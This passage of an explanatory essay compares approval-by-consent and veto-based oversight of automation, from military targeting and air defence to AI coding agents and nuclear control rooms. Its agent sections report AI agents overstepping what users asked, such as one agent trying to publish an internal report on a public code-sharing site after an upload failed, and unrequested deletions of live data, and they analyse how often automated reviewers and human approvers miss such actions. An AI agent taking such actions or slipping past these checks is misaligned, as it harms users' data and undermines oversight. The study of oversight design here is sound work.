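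Leaving the level open lets one policy cover both a ship under missile attack and a drone looking for a parked lorry, but it also makes the policy hard to enforce. Hawley says the same of an older requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if there was a "warm body at the system's control station".

### A thousand targets in a day

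Approving attacks on fixed sites should be easier than deciding whether to shoot at something that may arrive in a minute, but a large number of targets can make it hard too. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed the method of attack and the munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that such software condenses hours or days of planning into minutes.

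*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer. If 20 teams had shared 1,000 targets equally, each would have had almost half an hour per target. Officers may also have approved many of the targets weeks before the war, in which case the first day's pace reflects how fast the forces could launch.

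Speed still affects the people who approve targets. A specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) thought the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If the number of targets grows faster than the time available for review, reviewers have less time for each one.

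### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that at least 120 children were killed. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

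Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. Sources told CNN, whose report KEYT carried, that the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A person familiar with the preliminary finding said US Central Command took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information also showed a school there. But a reviewer who had only the old record would have had little reason to doubt the target.

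Accounts differ on why nobody corrected the record and how much Maven contributed. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. Both could be true, because software that draws on a database may recommend a school if the database lists it as a base. The account most damaging to the people in charge comes from three sources who spoke to CNN. They said that the target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

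The Washington Post (2026) confirmed in March that an initial investigation appeared to show that the US military had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, and in May its commander said that the full investigation was "coming to an end". In October, DeCamp cited a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the results until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

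The best evidence of the latest findings is therefore second-hand. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed to the strike. Although the headline blames the AI system, reliance on it was only one of several reported causes. The UN mission separately found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

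### What an approval can show

A person probably approved the U.S. strike on an Iranian school. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a human made the final decision, though he was not reporting evidence from the inquiry.

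If the person who approved the target did not know there was a school at the site, the approval was uninformed, but not necessarily careless. The approver might have spent an hour studying a record that was wrong, or might have dismissed an alert in two seconds. Approval fatigue may have played a part, but the strike alone is not evidence of it. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know which records the approver opened, which warnings appeared, and how long the approver had to decide. It would also help to know what share of proposed targets reviewers rejected, although a low share could mean either good proposals or poor checking.

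One school among 1,000 targets is a minimum count of errors, not an error rate, because news organisations reported damage to other civilian sites and some mistakes may never come to light. An error rate of 1% would mean 130 wrong targets among the 13,000 struck in the first month.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures do not settle the matter either, because they are old for a fast-improving technology and measure object recognition, while the error reported at Minab was in a database. A perfect image recogniser would have helped only if somebody had used it to compare new pictures of the site with old ones.

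A second approval might not have helped either, if both officers had read the same outdated record. Management by exception would have had the same weakness, because an officer with veto power who read that record would have had no more reason to object. A check against separate information, such as a recent photograph or a public map, would be more useful.

### Whether every strike should wait

Some campaigners and researchers want a person to approve every attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics opposed to autonomous weapons, has argued that whoever controls an attack needs a full understanding of the target area, enough time to think about the target, and a way to call the attack off quickly. By that standard, the Minab approval would fail if the approver lacked current information, and the decision to fire on the Tornado, made in a minute from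 a symbol on a screen, would probably fail too. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air defence, examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside Iran Air 655 and two other airliners shot down by air defence missiles. Cases like these support the campaigners' view that putting a person at the controls is not enough.

Those who design and operate missile defences reply that some attacks leave no time for an operator to approve each engagement. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. He also warns of crews who trust the automation too little and hold it back. Suppose 20 missiles arrive together, and an operator has a minute to respond and needs ten seconds to judge each one. Under management by consent, the operator could approve fire against only six of them, leaving the other 14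 unopposed. Management by exception would let the system fire at all 20.

This is a strong argument for management by exception in that situation, but it depends on the missiles being real, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a missile that did not exist. The argument also applies only to defence against incoming weapons. Commanders can usually wait a day for a new satellite photograph before striking a building on a target list. If they want to achieve surprise by hitting 1,000 targets at once, they have less time to wait once the war begins, but they can check the photographs beforehand.

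## Frequent approval requests and AI agents

The value of an approval depends partly on how many others the same person has to give, whether for military targets or computer commands. Too many requests can overload people, delaying their answers and harming their other work. They can also cause approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less carefully as they answer one after another. Overload shows up in workload and results, but the only sure sign of fatigue is that people let more bad requests through.

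### New schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested how the rate of requests affects a person supervising several unmanned vehicles. In the simulation, the vehicles searched an area, tracked the targets they found and destroyed hostile ones. Planning software could produce a new schedule within seconds, but it was set to prompt operators only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

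*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes the prompts. A button turned green and a sound played. The operator could then open a display that compared the new schedule with the current one, and accept, reject or edit the new one. Operators could also open the display at any time. If they ignored a prompt, the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan and could still swap tasks among themselves. This was management by consent with a mild default when the operator didn't respond, because all that was lost was the improvement the new schedule would have brought.

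Operators who received prompts more often were busy more of the time, and their missions went worse. The prompts may not explain all of this, because at least a third of the operators ignored the preset intervals. Cummings and colleagues link poor performance to people who disregarded the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own. Clare's *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010) reports that the "Consenters", who worked well with the planner, had a lower workload and better results. But operators chose whether to follow the prompts, and perhaps the more capable ones were more willing to. About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

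In a follow-up experiment, Clare and colleagues gave 29 operators a dial that set the interval between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds or switched the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 and 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 62% of the missions. On average, they chose fewer prompts when the interval started at 30 or 45 seconds and more when it started at 120, possibly because they were bored.

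Workload no longer differed between the three starting rates, so the dial seems to have helped people avoid overload. But operators still found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, in missions that started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets in missions that started at 45 seconds than in the others. These differences are odd because operators opened the schedule display about equally often whatever the starting rate. Perhaps the alerts hurt performance somewhat by interrupting people who had no intention of responding.

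The best rate may also depend on the goal. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, which appears to describe the same follow-up, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking.

These experiments measured workload and mission results, not how often operators caught a bad schedule, so they are better evidence of overload than of approval fatigue. They also give no reason to think that the operators who agree most readily are the best supervisors. In the 2010 experiment, people with video game experience worked more closely with the automation and performed better. But *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) found that frequent players were prone to trust the scheduler too much. Those primed to trust it less performed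 10% better than those primed to trust it more.

### How an AI agent asks permission

An AI agent that writes software can read and change files and run commands on the user's computer. One that uses a browser can fill in forms and press buttons. The AI model proposes these actions, and the program around it, often called the harness, carries them out. The harness can therefore stop before an action, show it to the user and wait for approval. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, include approval gates among the main features of a harness, along with isolated workspaces and permission settings.

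Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally worked by consent unless the user changed its settings. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user had to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic called this a safe default but noted that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

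Suppose a user asks a coding agent to correct the dates on a company's invoices. The table follows this invented task under three arrangements.

| What the agent does | Approval of each action | Approval of a plan | User free to interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code and finds the faulty line | No request, because reading changes nothing | The agent proposes to correct the line, run the tests and upload the result, and the user approves | The agent goes ahead |
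| Corrects the line | The user approves the edit | The plan covers it | The agent goes ahead |
| Runs the tests, which fail because the test database is out of date | The user approves the command | The plan covers it | The agent goes ahead |
| Deletes the database and builds a new one | The user approves or refuses the command | The plan does not mention it, so the agent should ask again | The agent goes ahead unless the user stops it in time |
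| Runs the tests again, and they pass | The user approves the command | The plan covers it | The agent goes ahead |
| Uploads the corrected code | The user approves the command | The plan covers it | The agent goes ahead |

If the agent has picked the wrong database and it contains customers' records, the deletion is the only step that matters. A user who approves each action gets five requests, and the third, for the deletion, may look much like the other four. A user who approves a plan gets a second request, for the deletion, only if the agent treats it as a departure from the plan. A user who is simply free to interrupt gets no requests. This is management by exception without a veto window, and a deletion can finish before anybody has read the command.

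### What users do with the requests

Claude Code's users accept 93% of its approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97%, according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic found in a study of the tool's use that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. They may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

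Many users limit how many approval requests they get. They can write rules that let certain commands run without a request, and by June 2026 almost half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of the rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program comes close to allowing everything, because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

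Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits change as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks.

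People seem to move from management by consent towards management by exception as they get to know the agent. Growing trust may not explain all of this shift. Anthropic points out that the default settings required approval for every action, and users may have changed them to suit their own preferences.

The higher interruption rate is encouraging but doesn't prove that experienced users supervise more closely. If their turns contain three times as many actions as new users' turns, interrupting 9% of turns rather than 5% would mean fewer interruptions per action. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. People who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten.

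### What a high approval rate means

Users who approve 97% of requests may be clicking by reflex, as Anthropic suggests many are, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose two users each see 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and approve 97%. A careful user might refuse the 10 harmful requests and another 20 because they would prefer a different approach. A careless user might refuse 30 at random, which would stop an average of 0.3 harmful actions.

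Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. This is plausible, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If a user objects to each step with a probability of 3%, independently of the other steps, the chance that they reject a plan with n steps is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This reaches 39% at about 16 steps, without extra scrutiny. Users may also reject a plan because reading it made them realise they wanted something else.

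A better measure is the share of harmful requests that users refuse, alongside the share of sound requests that they refuse. Both are needed because a user who refused everything would catch every harmful request and get no work done. Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who supervise AI systems on questions such as how often they override the system and how often they go along with it. Such surveys would be useful, but an override rate has the same weakness as an approval rate unless somebody also knows when the system was wrong, which is easiest to find out by planting some bad requests.

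### Catching a planted command

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

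Testers' refusal rate also fell as requests added up, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment for the planted command at random. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from other software, or they may not have cared much about files that belonged to nobody. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder, so 13.6% may well be too low for ordinary work. Anthropic also did not publish how often the testers refused safe commands. It ran the study before making automated review the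 default, and had a commercial interest in the result. Still, more careful users would have to do several times better than 13.6% to reach 89%.

A human check would have added very little to the automated one. The testers refused only six commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and the user would have had to answer every request in the session. Wilson and colleagues cite a broader analysis by Vaccaro and others, covering more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together made worse decisions than the better of the two alone. Performance fell where the AI was better than the person and rose where it was not.

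Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Where users had approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. With automated review, the share was 2.4%. But users had chosen between manual approval and automated review themselves, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

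### Limiting what the agent can damage

If people check less carefully as requests multiply, they may stop more harmful actions when software requests approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A user who has to approve every action, and who catches 5% of the harmful ones as the testers did late in their sessions, will stop 0.5 of them on average. If the software instead requests approval for only 50 actions, including nine of the ten harmful ones, and the user catches 17% of those nine, they will stop about 1.5 on average. At five seconds a request, they will also spend about four minutes answering instead of 83.

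Most of the harmful actions still get through in this example, and the user is never asked about one of them. The benefit of asking less often depends on which requests designers remove, and therefore on how they sort actions by risk.

A sandbox, or isolated workspace, removes the need for many requests because the agent can't affect anything outside it. If the invoice agent had worked on a copy of the company's data, its deletion of the wrong database would have taken a few minutes to undo. Anthropic describes its own sandbox as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability. A task that needs the network or the rest of the computer also breaks the isolation. This argument rests on how the sandbox is designed, and Anthropic does not give figures for how many requests or accidents it prevents.

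Isolation also doesn't protect against mistakes in the work itself. An agent can write the wrong tax rate into an invoice program without leaving the sandbox, and the error will cause harm once the company uses the program.

Claude Code's newer automatic mode applies a looser version of the same idea. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval from a person or the automated reviewer. Unapproved edits are tolerable because programmers usually keep a project under version control, which lets them review and undo changes. This avoids many approval requests, but somebody has to read the changes afterwards, and users who approved edits without reading them may not read them later either.

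### Letting software review routine actions

Claude Code's automatic mode sends most other actions, including shell commands, to a separate AI model that reviews them in place of the user. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive but wrong one could lead the reviewer to approve a harmful command.

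The review has two stages. A quick check screens each action and errs toward blocking. A slower check then reconsiders any action the first one flags. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the software prompted the user for instructions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

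The slower, full review wrongly blocks far fewer harmless actions than the quick check alone, but it lets more harmful ones through. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones and the full review blocked 0.4%. In another Anthropic test, on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full review missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full review's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

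In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. People make the same kind of mistake when they treat an old instruction as covering a new case. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

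When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good reviewer blocks are harmless. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, this reviewer would stop about 0.8 harmful actions and four harmless ones in every 1,000. Blocking a harmless action matters little as long as the agent tries another way. If every blocked action went to the user for approval instead, about one request in six would be for a harmful action, compared with one in 1,000 if the user had to approve every action.

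Anthropic began making this mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Users of the new default have in effect moved from management by consent to management by exception, with a machine doing most of the checking. Anthropic reports that among business customers that adopted the mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may be because the most productive programmers were the quickest to switch. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also offers a mode called Auto-review.

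Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and some users return to consent for such work. An engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks them when necessary, but he goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. Running several sessions has a drawback similar to that of supervising several unmanned aircraft. If one session suddenly needs an answer, he has to work out what that agent has been doing while he was watching the others.

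### Approving a plan

A plan combines many requests into one, which comes before the work starts, when changes are easy to make. In the scheduling experiments, operators approved the list of tasks, and the vehicles decided among themselves which would do each one. Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, found that this kind of human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, though it made no significant difference to tasks that needed fast and precise calculation. This supports asking people about goals and priorities, on which they may know something the software doesn't. It does not show that approving a plan works better than approving each action, because the researchers did not compare the two.

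The main drawback of approving a plan is that the agent may find something unexpected while carrying it out. In the invoice task, the user approved the plan before anybody knew that the tests would fail. The harness could compare each command with the plan and ask the user about any departure, but this only works if the plan is specific. A plan to "get the tests working" could be taken to cover deleting the database. But if the plan listed every command in advance, it would take as long to read as the separate requests, and most of it would be wrong after the first surprise.

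A user may want to accept most of a plan and change the rest, like a pilot who wants a new runway but not the deletions that come with it. The operators in the scheduling experiments could do this by editing a schedule before accepting it.

Users can also group requests over time by telling the software not to ask again about a certain kind of action. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either done this for shell commands or switched off permission requests altogether. An approval of this kind still applies after the situation has changed, so permission to delete files that was sensible in a folder of temporary files may be disastrous later in a folder of customer records.

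### When nobody answers

Under management by consent, an unanswered request should not turn into permission. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a prototype that holds an action until a person decides, and refuses or postpones it if time runs out. In 200 tests of timeouts and emergency stops, the prototype never let the action through. The tests do not show whether people who use it get better results.

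An agent loses time while it waits for approval. If it needs approval ten minutes into a six-hour job and its user has gone to bed, the user will find a question in the morning and very little finished work. This probably helps explain why people switch off permission requests before leaving an agent to run overnight. According to Anthropic, if Claude Code has no way to reach a user and the reviewer blocks too many actions, the software ends the run instead of waiting.

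The default was less disruptive in the scheduling experiments, where the unmanned vehicles kept working on the last approved plan. A coding agent could similarly set aside an action that needs approval and continue with work that does not depend on it. In the invoice task, it could leave the database alone, check the rest of the program for similar date errors and prepare the correction for the user to read. This would save less time when each step depends on the one before.

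A late answer can also be out of date. An agent may ask at midnight to delete a database that looks unused. If a colleague starts using it at seven, the user may wake up and approve the deletion without knowing that. The agent should check the database again before deleting it, and ask again if anything has changed, even though that means one more request.

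## Choosing an arrangement for each task

Checking with the user again is worthwhile before an agent deletes a database, but not before it corrects a spelling mistake. The same agent can work by consent for deletions and by exception for small edits, so its designer has to choose an arrangement for each kind of action.

### Grounds for the choice

An action that is easy to undo seldom needs approval in advance. But somebody has to notice the mistake before it does harm, and some actions can only be partly undone. If a company emails its price list to a competitor, for example, it can apologise, but the competitor will still know the prices.

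The harm a wrong action could do is a reason to choose management by consent, while harm from delay is a reason to choose management by exception. Both harms can change with the circumstances. Restarting a server at three in the morning may inconvenience nobody, while the same restart at noon could interrupt thousands of customers.

The cost threshold weighs the two harms by the automation's reliability, which has to be measured for this kind of action in these conditions. An overall figure can mislead, as it would have with Patriot's reports of different kinds of missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews the control rooms of nuclear plants, suggests a colour code for current reliability in its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. Green means that conditions match those the automation was built for, yellow means that they have begun to differ, and red means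 that operators can no longer rely on the automation.

The operator must also be able to judge the proposal. If they can't tell a good one from a bad one, asking for approval adds delay and very little protection. The designer must then find another check, split the proposal into parts that a person can assess, or let the operator set limits on what the automation may do.

Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, quote further criteria from the NRC's guidance on dividing work between people and machines. Automation suits work that needs a very fast response, constant repetition or great precision. People should do work that needs their knowledge and judgement, or that keeps them aware of the situation and prevents boredom. Keeping people aware seems a weak reason on its own to ask for their approval, since approving an action often does little for awareness.

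### Three actions by the same software

Suppose the owner of a small firm uses software that can freeze the firm's payment card, pay suppliers, and trade currencies to get the ones the firm needs for its bills. The table applies the five grounds to these invented cases.

| Ground | Freezing the card after suspicious purchases | Paying a large invoice to a new bank account | Making hundreds of small currency trades a day |
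|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody undo it? | Yes, within minutes | Often not | Yes, at a small loss on each trade |
| Harm if it is wrong | The owner can't pay for lunch | The firm loses the whole sum | Small for one trade, large if the mistake repeats |
| Harm from delay | A thief keeps spending | Perhaps a late fee | Prices move within seconds |
| Reliability | Many false alarms | Good, except against a skilled fraud | Good in ordinary markets, unknown in a crisis |
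| Can the owner judge it? | Yes, they know what they bought | Only by checking with the supplier | Not trade by trade |
| Suitable arrangement | Exception, with a short veto window | Consent | Limits set in advance |

When software flags purchases on a card as possible fraud, the card should freeze unless the owner confirms within about a minute that they are genuine. If a needless freeze costs the firm 50 and an unchecked thief costs it 2,000, freezing is the better default as long as more than about 2.4% of the unanswered alerts are real. It can therefore make sense to let software act unless someone vetoes it, even if it is often wrong.

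The payment should wait until the owner approves it. If a fraudulent invoice would cost 100,000 and a late fee 200, more than 99.8% of unanswered invoices would have to be genuine before paying them by default made sense. But consent only helps if the owner checks something other than the request. Rereading a forged invoice won't reveal that the account number is the forger's, but calling the supplier on a number the firm already had might.

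The owner can decide how much the software may trade in a day and when it must stop. Those decisions are few enough to think about, unlike hundreds of trades, which the owner can't usefully approve or veto.

### What pilots prefer

In a survey by Olson and Sarter, 206 airline pilots ranked management by consent, management by exception and full automation for 15 scenarios. The pilots strongly preferred consent, citing control as their main reason. Their preferences shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, and when the task was less critical.

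Two of these shifts fit the grounds above, because time pressure makes delay more harmful and a less critical task makes a mistake less harmful. The shift under high workload is harder to justify. Busy pilots are less likely to answer in time, but that alone does not make exception the better default. The pilots may have wanted to avoid the effort of answering requests, which is a real burden. But choosing exception when they are busy would let the automation act alone when they are least likely to catch its mistakes.

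Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% had been surprised by automation, which helps explain why they wanted control. But in Olson and Sarter's experiment, hidden side effects also surprised the pilots who worked by consent.

Substantial numbers of pilots also said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult or both. Either fault can be dangerous. Overriding was too easy in the early version of Auto GCAS. Olson describes a case where it was too difficult, the crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot had accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots tried to keep descending. The design at that time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A pilot who has lived through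 a milder version of this might well ask for management by consent, though an easier override would address the fault more directly.

Pilots' preference for consent is good evidence that they will accept and use it, but weak evidence that it works. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the NRC, describe a 2008 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in which students managed a simulated spacecraft's life-support system by hand or with one of three aids. The most automated aid diagnosed the fault and repaired it once the student approved, which is management by consent. While the aids worked, students did better with them than without. But when an aid was wrong, students followed it about half the time, and having to approve the repair made little difference to that rate. Students who only approved repairs also seemed to lose some of their skill at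 doing the job by hand.

A 2001 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues tested a veto on similar work. In its most automated version, the system repaired a fault unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In 10% of the trials the system gave no help, and the students had to find and deal with the fault alone. Students who were used to the veto version coped worse, and so did those used to a version that named the fault but left the repair to them. Students whose system had only guided their search performed more consistently. Neither experiment compared consent directly with exception, but together they suggest that how ready an operator is to take over depends more on who diagnoses the fault than on who gives the final permission.

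### Switching as workload changes

The best arrangement for an action may change during a shift, so some systems can switch between arrangements. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the operator chooses the level of automation, from adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level in response to a trigger. The trigger might be an event in the plant, a drop in the operator's performance, or a sign of high workload such as a change in heart activity.

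The NRC guidelines give the example of starting up a reactor. Some new designs use management by consent for this. The automation completes one sequence of steps and stops, and the operator checks the result and authorises the next. An adaptable version could let the operator switch to management by exception, so that the automation checked its own work and stopped only if something unexpected happened.

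In most experiments on switching, researchers varied how much of the work the automation did, and few compared approval with a veto. The results are mixed. O'Hara and Higgins report that students supervising several autonomous vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they ordered the changes themselves than when a drop in their performance triggered them. Ordering the changes also increased their workload, because deciding when to switch is itself a task. In an experiment with a remotely operated robot arm, combining the two methods produced the best results and the lower workload. The system could change the level by itself, and the operator could also order a change or override one.

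Another study found that switching harmed performance when people were already very busy, which is when a workload trigger would act. In an experiment with the video game Tetris, switching in either direction between manual and automated play disrupted players' ability to rotate the blocks mentally. The switches followed a fixed schedule, so some probably came at bad moments, and a well-chosen trigger might do less harm.

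Switching a task between automation and manual control can also help people supervise the automation. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, automation monitored the engines but periodically gave the job back to the participants. They were later about 66% better at noticing when the automation failed. The evidence is limited, however. O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage such failures, and the participants in the 1996 study were not professional pilots.

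The main danger is that the operator loses track of which arrangement is active. An operator who misses a change from consent to exception will think that ignoring a proposal blocks it, but the automation will carry it out. An operator who misses the opposite change will expect the automation to proceed when it is waiting for consent. The first mistake can cause an error of commission and the second an error of omission. This kind of confusion probably contributed to Patriot's shootdown of the F/A-18.

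This difference suggests that switching from consent to exception needs different rules from switching back. Where waiting is safe, a system could return to consent automatically, but only the operator should be able to switch it to exception. For an action that can't wait, such as avoiding a collision, returning to consent would be more dangerous than switching to exception.

The NRC guidelines recommend telling operators about an automatic change early enough for them to stop it, and confirming it afterwards. A system that follows this advice applies management by exception to the change itself. If high workload triggers the change, the operator gets the notice when they are least likely to read it.

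Triggers can also act too often. Higgins and colleagues point out that if an operator's performance hovers around the threshold, the arrangement could change every few seconds. A short delay before each change would help by giving brief peaks in demand time to pass. Higgins and colleagues add that operators may find it hard to remember who is responsible for what if a system has too many settings. There is less to remember with only two arrangements than when each of 20 actions can switch separately.

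### Setting limits in advance

Under delegation, the operator decides beforehand what the automation may do alone, and the automation must ask about anything else. The firm's owner might allow currency trades of up to 5,000 each and 100,000 a day, and require the software to stop if a price moves by more than 3%. The owner has then consented to the limits, and the software manages trades within them by exception, going ahead unless the owner objects.

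The owner can set these limits on a quiet morning, with time to look things up, instead of answering requests while serving customers. Delegation also suits what people seem to want. O'Hara and Higgins cite the human factors researcher Christopher Miller, who observed that operators rarely want to hand over a whole task and usually prefer to hand over part of it, such as gathering information.

A limit on the total matters as much as a limit on each action. Without a daily cap, a faulty trading program could make a thousand permitted trades and lose far more than its owner would have approved. Limits should also expire or depend on conditions, because an owner who set them in a calm market may forget them in a crisis.

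Designers also choose how freely the operator can write the limits. Higgins and colleagues describe the trade-off. Operators can train on a few prepared settings and change between them quickly, but none may fit the situation exactly. Settings that operators define themselves fit better, but they take effort to set up, and no training can cover every combination. A reasonable compromise would be a few prepared settings with one or two numbers the operator can adjust.

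NASA's air traffic software shows that such limits can work in a demanding task, but the researchers chose the limits, not the controllers. The experiment in which students ordered their own changes of automation indirectly supports letting operators choose, since it suggests that the extra effort can improve results.

### How nuclear plants use the two arrangements

Nuclear plants are a good test of choosing an arrangement for each action, because the actions in one control room differ widely. Under the NRC guidelines, automation can operate by consent or by exception, but some actions must be automatic. These include shutting down the reactor in an emergency and starting emergency cooling, which operators can't do reliably in the time available. The guidelines recommend that operators be able to redirect, stop and take over from most other automation.

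O'Hara and colleagues adapted these levels from Billings but changed the meaning of "exception". In the guidelines, automation that works by exception carries out routine steps, stops when something unexpected happens, and needs the operator's approval for critical decisions. The operator can intervene at any time, as under Billings's definition, but doesn't have to spot every problem. Like the assistant who went through Taylor's reports, the automation has to find the exceptions, and it waits if nobody responds to one.

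This mixture is attractive because people get requests only about unusual events, but it fails when the automation doesn't detect an unusual event. The guidelines describe automation that keeps the water in a tank at the right level. If the tank leaks, the automation pumps in more water and the level stays normal, so operators may not know about the leak until the pump can no longer keep up. The guidelines recommend that the display show the equipment as well as the result. In this example, an operator could then see the pump working unusually hard.

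For management by consent, the guidelines recommend showing which steps the automation has finished, which remain, and whether conditions are right for continuing. At each stop, the display should list the valid choices and what each would lead to. These may include going back to an earlier task or skipping one, which is better than offering only "accept" or "reject", as in the runway changes that gave pilots trouble. For management by exception, the display should show why the automation stopped. These are criteria for reviewers, not legal requirements, and the NRC can accept a design that departs from them.

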